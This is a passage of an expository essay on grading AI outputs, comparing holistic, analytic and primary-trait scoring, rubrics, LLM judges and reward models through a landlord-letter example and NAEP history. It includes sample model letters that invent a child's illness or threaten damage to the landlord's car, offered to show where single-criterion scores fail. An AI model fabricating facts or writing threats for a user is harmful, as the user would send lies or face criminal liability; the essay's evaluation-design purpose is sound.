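# Single-criterion and holistic grading of AI model outputs

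## Ways of grading a text and the terms used for them

A grader can give a text one mark for the whole, separate marks for several properties, or a mark for the one property the task depends on most, or can judge which of two texts is better. Teachers and examiners developed these methods for student essays. Haswell and Elliot (2019), in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, describe a British trial of about 1934 in which ten experienced teachers scored 75 essays by impression on a hundred-point scale, then scored another 75 separately for ideas, vocabulary, grammar and punctuation, sentence structure, spelling and handwriting. *(Re)Articulating Writing Assessment* dates the establishment of reliable procedures for essay marking to the 1960s and early 1970s. Developers of language models have since adopted these methods and much of the vocabulary, but the terms have changed meaning,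 and "holistic" in particular now refers to procedures that have little in common.

### Two letters to a landlord

A user asks a model for a letter asking a landlord to repair broken heating this week. Suppose that two responses come back. Response A reads:

> The heating in my flat stopped working on Monday. Please tell me which day this week you will have it repaired.

Response B reads:

> I hope that you and your family are well. I have enjoyed living in the flat very much, and I appreciate the care you take of the building. I am sorry to trouble you, but the heating has stopped working and the rooms grow quite cold in the evenings. I would be very grateful if you could have it repaired. Thank you, as always, for your help.

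B is warmer and better phrased, but it sets no date. The marks below are made up, though a reasonable grader might give them.

A *holistic score* is one number for the overall quality of a response, with no separate scores for its parts. On a scale of 1 to 6, a grader who finds response A adequate but curt and response B gracious might score A at 4 and B at 5.

*Analytic scoring* means scoring several criteria separately and usually combining the scores. A *criterion* is one stated property that a response can have, lack or have to some degree. With five points each for content, organisation, tone and language, A might earn 4, 3, 3 and 4, for a total of 14 out of 20. B might earn 3, 4, 5 and 5, for a total of 17, scoring a point lower than A on content because of the missing date but higher on the other three criteria.

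*Primary-trait scoring* grades a text only on the trait that is decisive for its particular task and purpose. Education Week (1981) gave an example from a state writing test, scored from one to four, in which a writer asked for directions succeeds if a reader who follows them ends up in the right place. The landlord letter succeeds if it presses the landlord to commit to a repair this week. A rough scoring guide might award 4 points for naming the fault and asking for a date this week, 3 for asking for a repair this week without making the fault clear, 2 for asking for a repair but leaving the time open, and 1 for no request at all. A gets 4 and B gets 2.

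An *overall preference* is a judgement that one of two responses is better as a whole. The grader reads both letters and picks one, here B, without having to give either a score.

| Method | Response A | Response B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic score (1–6) | 4 | 5 | B |
| Analytic rubric (four criteria, 20 points) | 14 | 17 | B |
| Primary-trait guide (1–4) | 4 | 2 | A |
| Overall preference | not chosen | chosen | B |

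COERLL's *Assessing Writing*, a teaching site from the University of Texas, tells language teachers that analytic, holistic and primary-trait scoring should give similar scores for the same piece, although each focuses on a different facet. The two letters are a case where the scores might differ. However, a grader with the cold flat in mind could give A a higher mark than B and still be scoring holistically. A reader couldn't tell from the score how the grader had reasoned. Rexford Brown, of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), an American testing programme, complained in the Journal of Basic Writing's *Evaluation* (1978) that after a holistic scoring everyone knows that one paper ranks above another, but no one knows why. He added that the top papers might all be bad.

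### Rubrics, judges and reward models

A *rubric* is a written set of one or more criteria with instructions for scoring them. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard for rubrics used on model outputs. The criteria should be stated in natural language, organised and divided into independent units, and a second grader should be able to check each one. By that standard, a scale for general impression is only a forerunner of a rubric, though educators have long called such scales "holistic rubrics". Some papers on language models also call a single criterion a "rubric", so a response "has thirteen rubrics" where a teacher would say that one rubric has thirteen lines.

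Criteria differ in the answers they allow. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), software for grading with rubrics, distinguishes binary criteria, which a response meets or doesn't, from ordinal criteria, which have ordered levels, and nominal criteria, which have unordered categories. "Asks for a repair date" is a binary criterion. Rating the letter's politeness on four levels is ordinal, and classifying the letter as a request, a complaint or a threat is nominal.

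An *LLM judge* is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade a model's output, sometimes its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which provides a question and a response and tells the judge to write an analysis, then give a single whole-number rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The term refers to the grader, whatever the grading method, so it would still apply if the model were given the four-level landlord guide instead, or were shown both letters and asked which is better.

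Developers train a *reward model* to predict the grades or preferences of human graders, then use its scores to train another model. When the human data are choices between pairs, the Bradley-Terry model is usually used to convert the difference between two scores into the probability that a grader prefers one output to the other. An LLM judge takes its criteria from a prompt that people can read and change, whereas a reward model usually has no written criteria because it learned from whatever its human graders rewarded.

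### Four choices behind two words

Grading methods called "holistic" or "single-criterion" can differ in four separate ways: how many criteria the grader judges, whether it grades a response alone or compares it with another, whether a criterion is specific to the task or applies to writing in general, and whether the grader receives several criteria in one request or in separate requests. Each term may specify some of these and leave others vague.

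A grading prompt can mention several criteria without asking for a verdict on each. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reproduces a prompt that tells the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, then return a single integer from 0 to 100 with no explanation. The result is a holistic score, which the four considerations may have shaped but which doesn't show how the judge assessed each one. In *Prosa*, a test of chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) also use "holistic" for a method in which the judge reads a whole checklist but gives one score from 1 to 10.

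Schipolowski and Böhme (2016), in *Assessment of Writing Ability in Secondary Education*, a study of German school essays, classify grading methods by whether the grader judges the whole text or aspects of it, and whether the result is one score or several. A holistic scale gives one score for the whole text. Analytic scales give separate scores for different aspects, which can be added up into a sum score. What they call "semi-holistic" scales give several broad scores, each based on the whole text; theirs covered content, style and correctness. A single criterion fits this scheme awkwardly, because it gives one score for one aspect without any adding up.

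Grading methods also differ in whether the grader sees one response or two. Researchers call scoring a single response *pointwise* and comparing two *pairwise*. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes pairwise judging as a function that takes an instruction and two responses and returns the label of one of them. Some versions also allow a tie. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise judgements are central to collecting preferences, and pointwise scores matter most where someone needs an absolute grade, as in marking a student's solution against a rubric. A pairwise grader can compare responses on a single criterion, such as which of two letters asks more clearly for a date, although people tend to associate pairwise grading with overall quality. Pointwise scoring can also involve comparison. The holistic scorers in the Education Week account first selected "anchor"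 papers to represent each of the eight points on their scale, so a 5 partly meant that a paper resembled the anchor for that score.

Criteria also differ in how many kinds of text they apply to. Correct spelling matters in nearly any text, a salutation matters in letters, and a request for a repair date this week matters in very few texts besides this one. Carr's *A Comparison of the Effects of Analytic and Holistic Rating Scale Types* (2000) treats this as a matter of degree, from generic to tailor-made scales, and separates it from the division between holistic and analytic scales. It puts primary-trait scales at the tailor-made end. The separation is useful because a single criterion can be quite generic, while a ten-line checklist can suit only one task. A judge that scores every response for "clarity" uses one criterion but is not doing primary-trait scoring, because the criterion isn't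 based on what a particular reader needs from a particular text.

Any grader can be given the criteria separately or together, but the choice matters most with machines, because software can put each question to a judge that has no memory of the previous one. In *per-criterion judging*, the grader receives one criterion at a time, in separate requests. In *whole-rubric judging*, it receives all the criteria at once and returns a verdict on each. Autorubric uses per-criterion judging by default, so three judges and ten criteria require thirty requests. This is meant to limit the *halo effect*, the influence of an overall impression, or of one criterion, on the score for another. For example, B's courtesy might lead a judge to credit the letter with a clear deadline that it lacks. Separate requests prevent the verdicts on other criteria from influencing the judge, but the courteous prose may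 still do so, because a request that asks only about the deadline still includes the letter.

Writers use "holistic" in conflicting ways. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, apply it to judging a whole rubric at once, although the judge still returns one verdict per criterion. Malaquias Junior and colleagues use the same procedure in the Prosa benchmark, where the judge receives a list of yes-or-no criteria in one request and answers each, but they call it "rubric scoring" and contrast it with holistic scoring. Older usage adds a third sense. Brown presented primary-trait scoring as a "modified holistic" approach, and Haswell and Elliot complain that writers have grouped it and several other procedures under "holistic" despite their incompatible rationales. Haswell and Elliot themselves reserve the word for a single mark on a whole essay that derives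 from two or more independent ratings. By that definition, a single score from one LLM judge would not qualify. It is closer to what they call connoisseurship, one reader's mark that nobody else checks.

So a claim that "holistic grading" did better or worse than grading by criteria means little unless the reader knows which of these procedures the graders followed. Below, "holistic score" always means one number for overall quality, and "whole-rubric judging" means asking for many verdicts in one request.

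### One criterion as the whole grade, and many criteria added up

Per-criterion judging and single-criterion grading are easy to confuse because in both the grader looks at one criterion at a time. In single-criterion grading the one verdict is the grade, whereas in per-criterion judging the verdicts are usually added up to give the grade.

The usual sum is a weighted one. For binary criteria with positive weights, Autorubric adds up the weights of the criteria that the response meets and divides by the total weight:

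score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here v is 1 if the response meets a criterion and 0 if it does not, and w is the weight of that criterion. Take three criteria for the landlord letter: it names the fault, it asks for a date this week, and it opens and closes with a courtesy. A meets the first two, and B meets the first and third. With equal weights, both letters score 2/3. If the weights are 2, 3 and 2, A scores 5/7, or 0.71, and B scores 4/7, or 0.57. The judge's verdicts are the same in both cases, and A comes out ahead in the second because whoever set the weights decided that the date was worth more than the courtesy.

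Autorubric also allows negative weights for faults. These reduce the numerator but not the denominator, and the software keeps the result between 0 and 1. A penalty of 1 for sentences irrelevant to the repair would lower B's score to 3/7, or 0.43.

A sum lets a response make up for failing one criterion by doing well on others, so B can earn more than half the marks without asking for a repair date. If the date is the only criterion, B gets no marks, however polite it is. The same rule would give full marks to a letter that demanded a repair by Thursday and insulted the landlord. Whether a single criterion is a sensible grade therefore depends on whether the task has one decisive requirement, and on how badly a response could go wrong in ways the criterion ignores.

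### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated judgements agree, whether they come from different graders or from the same grader at different times. Researchers usually report it as a percentage of agreement or as a coefficient, and some coefficients correct for chance agreement. *Validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure.

If ten graders all give B a 5 out of 6, the score is highly reliable. It may be right to read that score as a measure of how pleasantly the letter is phrased, but it may be badly wrong to read it as the letter's chance of getting the heating repaired this week. Validity therefore depends on how a score is used as well as on the method that produced it. Carr, drawing on a review by Brian Huot, reports that work on holistic scoring had tended to stress reliability over validity and had sometimes equated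 them. The two are just as easy to confuse when grading on a single criterion. Graders could agree perfectly on whether a letter contains a date, yet a letter that mentions only the date the boiler was installed would pass.

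## How primary-trait scoring works

Holistic scores gave NAEP little to report, though its purpose was to tell teachers and the public what American pupils could do. In *What We Know Now and How We Could Know More About Writing*, Brown (1978) imagined a student who earns a 5 on a paper at a September scoring session and a 6 on a later paper in May. He argued that the rise shows nothing, because graders cannot reliably repeat a holistic scoring.

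NAEP tried primary-trait scoring as a remedy in its second round of writing tests, in 1973–74, according to Haswell and Elliot. Richard Lloyd-Jones, who designed the method, described it in a 1977 chapter of Cooper and Odell's *Evaluating Writing*. Brown traced the method to elementary rhetorical theory. A carefully defined task makes certain demands of the writer, the writer succeeds by understanding and meeting them, and a grader can describe degrees of success in concrete terms.

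### From an aim to a set of levels

Writing a scoring guide begins with the aim of the writing to be scored. Lloyd-Jones sorted discourse by whether it is directed mainly at the writer's own feelings (expressive), a subject (explanatory) or a reader (persuasive). NAEP used a similar division, and Campbell's *Fourth Grade Writing Achievement and Instruction, 1974-1984* lists the tasks for nine-year-olds as persuasive, imaginative and informative. The aim comes first because a quality that helps one kind of writing may harm another. Applebee's *Issues in Large-Scale Writing Assessment* (2024) gives the example of science writing. English teachers would ordinarily object to its technical vocabulary, passive verbs and actions turned into nouns, but scientists have come to rely on these features for good reasons.

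The test writer then composes a task that sets the purpose and audience. Brown advised testers to ask in the assignment for whatever they meant to score, and warned that doing this precisely was extremely difficult.

It is less clear how much a stated audience changes what students write. Haswell and Elliot summarise a 1980 study in which Patrick Woodworth and Catharine Keech gave six high-school classes topics with no audience, an imagined audience or a real one. The scores did not differ significantly, and students tended to write an informal essay whoever the reader was. However, the graders scored holistically, and Keech doubted that holistic scores could detect differences unless they were fairly large. The study therefore can't show whether the pieces for a real reader suited that reader better, which a primary-trait guide would have measured.

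Next, the test writer states the trait that decides success as a phrase describing what the text has to achieve. Spelling and grammar matter only if they interfere with that.

The test writer sets the levels after reading trial responses, partly because students may understand the task differently from the person who wrote it. Haswell and Elliot report that James Gray and Leo Ruth's team at the Bay Area Writing Project, a California centre for writing teachers, found in 1982 that students' interpretations of a task differed from those of teachers and raters. Trial responses also show what partial success looks like. It is easy to describe a letter that works or one that fails, but the middle levels depend on how writers actually go wrong, which is hard to predict.

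Lloyd-Jones wanted the finished guide to include the task, the trait, an explanation of how the task should elicit the trait, the levels, and sample papers with the reasons for their scores. Scorers train on these samples before they mark anything that counts. According to Holderer (1992), in *The Use of the Modified Primary Trait Scoring Guide for Placing Students*, Lloyd-Jones also recommended keeping the guide specific to the topic to help scorers remember what the assignment required. To check consistency over the 1974–84 period, NAEP had graders score a fifth of the papers twice.

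### The children on the boat

For one task NAEP showed students a picture of five children playing on an overturned boat. The student was to write as one of the children, or as someone watching, and make a friend feel the experience too. The primary trait was "entry into the imaginary world of the picture". The guide, which Mullis (1976) reproduced in *Highlights and Trends from National Assessment*, included these levels, here in paraphrase:

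| Level | What the scorer looks for |
|---|---|
| No entry | A single statement, a list of disconnected details, or a plain report of what the picture shows, with no situation made out of them |
| Good entry | Signs of imagination, though the paper often falls short of a finished whole |
| Consistent entry | A structurally whole paper, developed enough to create a definite mood, with imaginative and evocative details |

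One sample response includes the sentence "The children are on top of the boat walking around." The sentence is accurate and grammatical, but a response made up only of such sentences would stay at the lowest level because its writer never imagines being in the picture.

Scorers also recorded secondary traits, noting whether the writer used fantasy, whether anyone in the story spoke, whose point of view the writer took, and which tense the writer used. Under the guide's rules for unclear cases, a quoted thought counted as dialogue, and scorers used the code for one speaker when they couldn't tell whether two remarks came from one speaker or two. Papers written entirely as "if I were on the boat" had their own tense category, hypothetical time.

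The task and the scoring guide are closely matched. Brown wrote that testers who want to know whether students can elaborate on a role expressively, while controlling point of view and tense, must set a task that requires this. The boat task does, so a scorer who notices inconsistent tense learns something about a skill the student needed for this piece.

### In what sense the method is holistic

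Lloyd-Jones's contemporaries classed his method as holistic scoring. The cataloguer who wrote the abstract of *Evaluating Writing* for ERIC, an American database of educational research, called it "a new holistic scoring procedure". The boat guide is holistic in the sense that the scorer reads the whole paper and gives one mark for the trait, without adding up marks for parts.

If "holistic" means a mark for overall quality, the boat guide isn't holistic, since a polished description can score at the bottom. NAEP treated primary-trait and holistic scoring as different measurements. Between 1974 and 1984 it had papers scored both ways, and reported the primary-trait result as "task accomplishment" and the holistic result as "overall fluency". According to Haswell and Elliot, the primary-trait scorers had guides with five levels, from unrateable to elaborated, while the holistic scorers had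 a six-point scale and no rubric, and calibrated their judgement on papers from the batch they were scoring.

Haswell and Elliot put primary-trait scoring on the border of analytic scoring, because the scorer attends to selected traits. Some teachers have used the name for scoring that is plainly analytic. In the 1980s, for example, outside raters using a *Primary Trait Analysis for Anderson's Biology Class* gave separate points to each section of a research paper, beginning with five for a title in the style of a science journal.

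### Why NAEP moved to general guides

Each new primary-trait task needs its own guide, trial responses, sample papers and training. Brown found the guides "complicated but teachable" and the tasks hard but not impossible to define. The work grows with the number of tasks, and the 1998 NAEP assessment had 23 topics for twelfth-graders alone.

Holderer wrote a scoring guide for a college placement test that needed less rewriting for each new topic. His students had to name a good place for a newcomer of their own age to make friends, describe it and say why it was good. Only one sentence in each of the top descriptions of his six-level guide referred to that assignment, so an examiner with a new topic could replace those sentences and keep the rest. This was possible because Holderer mainly wanted to measure fluency, which he could look for in an essay on almost any topic. It would be harder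 to reuse as much of a guide whose levels are all about the boat.

Scores were also hard to compare between tasks. A top mark for entering a picture and a top mark for persuading a head teacher reward different achievements, and neither guide establishes that they are equally hard to earn. When Applebee, Judith Langer and Ina Mullis wrote up NAEP's trends in 1986, they had about 2,500 papers from 1969–70 on one imaginative task, scored by primary trait, and about 400 on a different task, scored holistically. They left that round out and started from 1974.

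Applebee describes NAEP as moving from holistic ratings to primary-trait ratings specific to each prompt, and then to one rubric for each broad purpose of writing. By 1998 NAEP called its approach "focused holistic scoring", which White and Venneman, in *NAEP Scoring of Twelfth-Grade Informative Writing*, describe as a combination of the two older methods. Under a primary-trait guide, they write, a student asked about adventure movies would lose marks for writing about something else. Under the new guide, scorers rated the overall quality of the writing however the student chose to treat the topic, with detailed guidance directing their attention to organisation, development, syntax and mechanics. They were to read quickly and "supportively rather than critically", and to score on the total impression. The method assumed that no one factor in writing can be separated from the others, which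 is close to the opposite of Lloyd-Jones's premise.

NAEP used the same guide for every persuasive topic, and its narrative, informative and persuasive guides were much alike. White and Venneman say the guides were similar because most students had only 25 minutes. The design of the test was probably another reason. Applebee explains that NAEP gave students different, overlapping pairs of tasks so that it could relate performance on one task to another. It published results either for single prompts or as one total for writing, and a total is easier to defend when every guide describes the levels in the same way.

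One of the released topics shows what was lost in the change. Students read a conversation in which one friend says that people should vote as soon as they turn 18 and another doubts that a single vote can change anything. They had to say whether they would register and try to convince the friend they disagreed with. In the sample paper at the top level, "Excellent", the student begins by calling the effect of a single vote irrelevant, brings in the play *Inherit the Wind*, and argues that voting expresses the human freedom to think. The writing is impressive, but the student never says whether he or she will register. The "Uneven" sample, three levels lower, is full of misspellings, but its writer promises to vote and answers the doubting friend with arithmetic: if a measure passes by 50 to 49 and two opponents have failed to register, their votes would have defeated it. A guide written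 for this task, with "gives the doubting friend a reason to register" as the trait, might well have narrowed the gap between the two papers or even reversed their order.

Using the same scoring guide doesn't guarantee comparable scores either. Applebee notes that students make more errors as tasks get harder, perhaps because the difficulty takes up their attention, and that sentences are usually more complex in persuasion than in stories. If graders apply one standard for syntax to both, the scores partly reflect the task rather than the student's skill. Early NAEP tasks varied widely in difficulty. NAEP later began testing tasks beforehand and discarding the very easy and very hard ones. This made results steadier, but NAEP could no longer report which tasks weaker students could complete.

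The framework for the 2011 assessment kept focused holistic scoring but again tied it somewhat more closely to the purpose of the writing. Raters would still consider ideas, organisation and language, but as appropriate to each task's purpose and audience, and parts of the guide were tailored to three purposes: to persuade, to explain and to convey experience. Older students could choose their own form, such as a letter or a brochure, instead of using one set by the prompt. The plan also included analytic scoring of a smaller sample of papers, to give a more detailed profile. The National Assessment Governing Board's *2017 writing framework* again has a separate holistic guide for each of the three purposes, so neither framework restored a guide for every task.

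NAEP's difficulty with comparison is less of a problem for a developer who wants to know which of two language models writes better letters. Both models can answer the same tasks, and a grader can score both answers to each task with the same guide. Whether a 3 on one task equals a 3 on another matters only when the developer averages scores across tasks or compares models that were given different tasks. Writing the guides is still expensive.

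### A guide for the landlord letter

A letter that asks for a repair is persuasive, because it succeeds through what the landlord does next. The original request, for a letter about broken heating, leaves out things that a fair test should supply. A fuller version of the task might read:

> The heating in my flat stopped working on Monday. My landlord tends to put repairs off. Write me a short letter that gets him to commit to a repair this week.

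The reader, the purpose, the one relevant fact and the obstacle are now fixed. The obstacle is that the landlord delays, so the trait is that the letter presses the landlord to commit to a repair this week.

The test writer would then collect a few dozen letters from several models and read them before fixing the levels. Some letters would probably ask for the repair "as soon as possible". Others might ask for a reply this week and leave the repair itself for later, or mention a date that has nothing to do with the repair. The rough guide given earlier had no clear place for a letter that says "please fix the heating this week" and stops there. A revised guide could take in all of these:

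| Score | The letter |
|---|---|
| 4 | says that the heating has failed, and either asks for a repair on a particular day this week or asks the landlord to name the day |
| 3 | asks for a repair this week, but leaves the fault unclear or asks for no particular day |
| 2 | asks for a repair but leaves the time open, as with "soon", "as soon as possible" or "when convenient" |
| 1 | asks for no repair, even if it describes the fault |

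Two rulings would accompany it, similar to those in the boat guide. The first is that only a day for the repair counts, so the boiler's installation date earns nothing. The second is that a deadline for a reply does not count as a deadline for the repair.

The curt response A still gets 4 and the gracious response B still gets 2. To train scorers, the test writer would add one or two sample letters to the guide for each score, with a line on why each letter earns that score, then have two people score the same twenty letters separately and go through their disagreements with them. With an LLM judge, the test writer puts the guide and the sample letters in the prompt and compares the judge's scores with the two people's scores.

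### Letters that meet the criterion and should still fail

Two further letters expose the weakness of a single trait. Response C reads:

> The heating in my flat stopped working on Monday, and my daughter is now in hospital with pneumonia because of it. Please have it repaired on Thursday.

Response D reads:

> The heating in my flat stopped working on Monday. Have it repaired by Thursday, or your car will have no windows on Friday.

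The model invented the daughter, so the user would be sending a lie, and D is a criminal threat. Both letters still score 4 because they name the fault and a day. Stating the trait better would not easily exclude them, since the trait is pressure and both letters apply plenty of it.

Holderer raised the same objection to primary-trait scoring in his own field. A paper could show serious weaknesses in language and still get a satisfactory score if it met the rhetorical demands of the assignment. He wanted to send students with those weaknesses to a preparatory course, so his guide lowered the score of any paper that had one of a list of faults, such as true sentence fragments or strings of bare simple sentences. A paper otherwise good enough for a 5 or 6 got a 3, which was below the cutoff for the regular course, and one good enough for a 4 got a 2. Readers were to ignore routine spelling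 mistakes and simple comma errors unless they formed part of a larger pattern.

The general form of this remedy is a *minimum requirement*, a condition that a response must meet before its score on the main criterion counts. For the landlord letter there might be two: the letter threatens nothing unlawful, and it states nothing that the user did not supply. If t is the score on the four-level guide, then

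final score = t if the letter meets every minimum requirement, and 1 if it does not.

C and D both drop to 1. A weighted sum would penalize them less. If asking for a day this week has a weight of 3, and avoiding threats and avoiding inventions have a weight of 1 each, D earns 4 of the 5 available points, or 0.80, and a polite, truthful letter with no date earns 2, or 0.40. Under a minimum requirement, success on the main criterion cannot compensate for the threat. A letter also earns nothing extra for being honest and lawful, so the order among acceptable letters still depends on the trait alone.

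Minimum requirements need careful wording. "Contains no threat" would rule out a letter in which the tenant says she will ask the council to inspect the flat, which may be legitimate and effective. In Holderer's guide, two of the levels overlap. Level 3 covers a good paper with "one or more" of the listed faults, but the description of level 6 lowers a paper's score only for a significant number of them, so two careful readers could place the same paper three levels apart.

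The requirements also need to be few, because a dozen would bring back the long checklist that the single trait was meant to replace. If half of the otherwise good letters fail a requirement, the test writer has in effect added a second main criterion and should probably say so and score it by degrees.

### When reading the outputs changes the criteria

The second requirement is too broad. It fails Response B for opening with the pleasantry that the tenant has enjoyed living in the flat very much, because the user didn't supply that fact. A sensible test writer would narrow the requirement to invented facts that could affect how the landlord responds to the fault, which would still rule out the detail about the daughter in hospital. The test writer learned what the requirement should mean only by applying it to a letter.

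In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues called this *criteria drift*. They built a tool that helps developers turn criteria into automatic checks on model outputs, and watched nine practitioners use it. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to add criteria and reinterpret existing ones. Shankar and colleagues concluded that some criteria depend on the particular outputs the grader has seen. If they are right, nobody can write a complete guide in advance, and a guide may look complete only because nobody has tested it.

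This is a good objection to criteria written without reading any responses. It has less force against primary-trait scoring as Lloyd-Jones described it, because his procedure calls for reading trial responses before setting the final levels. The boat guide's category for papers written wholly in the "if I were on the boat" manner, for example, was probably added only after a student had handed one in. Revision of this kind is part of making the guide, as long as it stops before the actual scoring begins.

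The test writer should settle the guide on one set of letters and report results on another, since a guide adjusted to a particular set may fit its quirks too well. If a letter in the second set shows that a level is badly worded, the test writer should revise the guide and score every letter again, because the earlier marks came from a different version. Some revisions change more than the wording. Ruling that "by Friday" counts as a particular day only clarifies level 4, but deciding after fifty curt letters that courtesy should also count would change the trait being scored and the meaning of a 4.

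Criteria drift also differs from *rater drift*, in which the guide stays the same but graders come to apply it differently. In a 1981 review summarised by Haswell and Elliot, Edys Quellmalz of the University of California, Los Angeles, found that raters tired and slid back towards their personal standards, and that in some sessions they marked more harshly as the work went on. She suspected that total scores hid such shifts and advised collecting separate ratings for component features, at least while a scale was being developed. Repeated checks against sample papers can catch a grader who has become harsher, but they don't help when the samples reflect a criterion that the test writer no longer believes in.

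A scoring guide may need to change when a developer replaces the model, a problem NAEP largely didn't have. NAEP could give nine-year-olds the same task under identical procedures several years apart and expect much the same kinds of paper. A new model may write kinds of letters that didn't appear in any trial. For instance, it might advise the tenant to stop paying rent until the heating works, which the guide doesn't address. The developer then has to read a new batch of trial letters and, if the guide changes, rescore the old model's letters before comparing the two models.

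## The rhetorical situation when the writer is a language model

The guide for the landlord letter gives marks for what the letter is likely to make the landlord do. This approach assumes that someone has a cold flat, that someone else can have it repaired, and that a letter might persuade him to do so. Rhetoricians developed it for human speakers and writers, who usually had something at stake. A language model writing the letter does not need the flat repaired. Whether that undermines the method depends on which parts of the scoring rely on the writer and which on the situation.

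### Need, audience and constraints

The usual definition of a rhetorical situation comes from Lloyd Bitzer's *The Rhetorical Situation* (1992), first published in 1968. A rhetorical situation is a complex of persons, events, objects and relations with an actual or potential *exigence*, or "imperfection marked by urgency", that discourse could wholly or partly remove by influencing what people decide or do. Besides the exigence, the situation contains an audience and constraints, and all three exist before anyone writes.

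Many urgent problems do not meet this definition. Winter is an exigence, but no speech will end it, so Bitzer does not count it as rhetorical. He also excludes problems that people can solve with a tool or by their own action. Broken heating is a rhetorical exigence if the landlord has to send an engineer, but not if the tenant can restart the boiler by pressing a button. In that case, the best response to her request for a letter might be a sentence about the button.

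The audience consists only of people whom discourse can influence and who can then bring about the change. Of the three people who may read the landlord letter, only the landlord fits. The tenant reads it to decide whether to send it, and the grader reads it to mark it, but neither can have the boiler repaired. The tenant also needs a letter, and for that problem she is the audience of the model's reply. A reply can therefore please her without persuading the landlord. She may be delighted with the gracious Response B, send it, and still spend another fortnight in a cold flat. A grader who imagines the tenant's reaction is judging the text for a different audience than one who imagines the landlord's.

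Constraints are anything that can affect the decision, such as beliefs, facts, documents, motives and traditions. Here they include the landlord's habit of delay, the lease, the law on repairs and the tenant's need to stay on reasonable terms with him. Bitzer separates constraints already present from those the writer brings, such as arguments and style, and adds that each kind includes proper and improper ones. The model brought in the daughter with pneumonia in Response C and the threat to the landlord's car in Response D. These constraints might well work, but a minimum requirement excludes them because they are improper.

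In Bitzer's account, a strong and clear situation dictates the purpose, content and style of a fitting response, though the writer may misread what it requires. A primary-trait guide is roughly those requirements written down and divided into levels. Bitzer also observes that situations mature and decay. A tenant's request for a repair "this week" fits well on the Tuesday after the heating fails. After three weeks without a reply from the landlord, a fitting letter would probably mention the earlier requests and what the tenant will do next, so the guide would need new levels even though the boiler and the landlord were the same.

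### Do writers find situations or make them?

Richard Vatz, in *The Myth of the Rhetorical Situation* (1973), denied that a situation has any nature apart from how people perceive and describe it. Any event involves endless facts, from which a speaker picks a few, makes them salient, and gives them meaning through word choice. Vatz reversed Bitzer's claims, arguing that utterance invites exigence and that rhetoric controls how people respond to a situation. His main example was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which he thought was a crisis mainly because President Kennedy announced one on national television and backed it with troop movements and emergency committees. No crisis followed in 1970, when the prospect of a Soviet submarine base in Cuba arose and President Nixon chose not to create one.

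The two original letters give this view some support. The boiler is equally broken in both, but Response A emphasizes the breakdown and a repair date, while Response B emphasizes good relations and treats the cold as a minor problem. A landlord who knew about the flat only from the letter would learn of an urgent fault from A and a mild discomfort from B. Still, Vatz explains emphasis well but facts poorly, because the temperature in the flat doesn't depend on the letter, and a tenant who described a working boiler as broken would be lying.

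Scott Consigny (1974), in *Rhetoric and Its Situations*, took a position between them. Writers face particular facts that they did not choose and cannot wish away, but the facts are somewhat disordered and allow the problem to be stated in more than one way. A skilled writer finds a statement that makes the problem manageable. To explain how, Consigny turned to the old rhetorical idea of *topics*, general lines of argument that a speaker can carry from one case to another. Depending on the landlord, a tenant might argue from obligation (the lease), from interest (burst pipes cost more than an engineer's visit) or from goodwill (she has always paid on time).

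His position creates a difficulty for a scoring guide, because a good writer may restate the problem in a way that the test writer didn't foresee. Suppose that a model produces this:

> The heating stopped working on Monday. I have booked an engineer for Thursday and will take the cost off the rent, unless you tell me by Wednesday that you are sending your own.

Whether a tenant may do this depends on local law. The letter contains no request for a repair, so it scores 1 under the guide, yet it could easily get the flat warm sooner than Response A. The model replaced the goal of getting the landlord to act with the goal of getting the heating working. The test writer has to decide whether that is a better answer or an answer to a different task. Under the fuller prompt, the letter was meant to get the landlord to commit to a repair, which favours the low mark, though a tenant without heating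 might still prefer this letter.

In an evaluation, the test writer invents the situation by writing the prompt. In Bitzer's sense, a eulogy for someone who never existed is not rhetorical, even if it persuades someone, and neither is a speech that the plot of a play calls for. By that standard, a letter to an imaginary landlord isn't rhetorical, whoever writes it, and neither are the accounts of an overturned boat that the schoolchildren gave to an imaginary friend. The standard separates responses to tests from responses to real situations, and both people and models produce both kinds. Bitzer also allowed that a speech from a play could become rhetorical if a real situation arose that it responded to. When a tenant whose heating has failed asks a chatbot for a letter, both the exigence and the landlord who can remove it are real.

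### Who writes the letter

The word "writer" covers several jobs that one person usually does at once. The sociologist Erving Goffman separated them in his 1979 essay "Footing". The *author* chooses the words, the *principal* is the person whose position the words state, and the *animator* speaks them. A president who reads a speechwriter's text aloud is its principal and animator but not its author.

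The model is the author of the landlord letter. The tenant is the principal, because the complaint and the tenancy are hers and the landlord will hold her to what the letter commits her to. She is also the animator when she signs and sends it, and if she sends Response D, the police will come to her.

In *Generative AI and Sociorhetorical Views of Writing*, Thieme and Amell (2025) draw a similar division from speech-act theory, which studies what people do by saying things. In their view, someone who submits a machine's text under her own name, not the machine, supplies the intention behind it. This fits a tenant who reads the letter, approves it and posts it. It is less clear whether it fits a tenant who sends the letter unread, or who lets a software agent handle all her correspondence. She is still the principal, since the landlord will treat the letter as hers, but she never endorsed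 the wording.

The developers also share the author's role. Hinton (2025), in *Towards an Ethos of Machines*, calls the attitudes, intentions and choices of the people who create and control a model its "zero persona", and argues that these people and the user jointly create the speaker. In the landlord letter, the tenant mentioned the broken heating, but nobody asked for the paragraph of compliments in Response B, which may reflect what the developers rewarded.

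Separating the roles helps to assign faults. If neither the tenant's prompt nor the letter gives a deadline, the omission began with the principal. If she asked for a repair this week and the letter leaves the time open, the author is at fault. In most tests of models, the tenant is invented and nobody posts the letter, so there is no principal or animator and the grade can only cover the author's work.

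### Does the method need a writer with a purpose?

One could argue that primary-trait scoring cannot apply to a model's text at all. Premise by premise, the argument runs:

1. Primary-trait scoring judges how well a text achieves its purpose.
2. A text has a purpose only if its writer has one.
3. A language model has no purposes.
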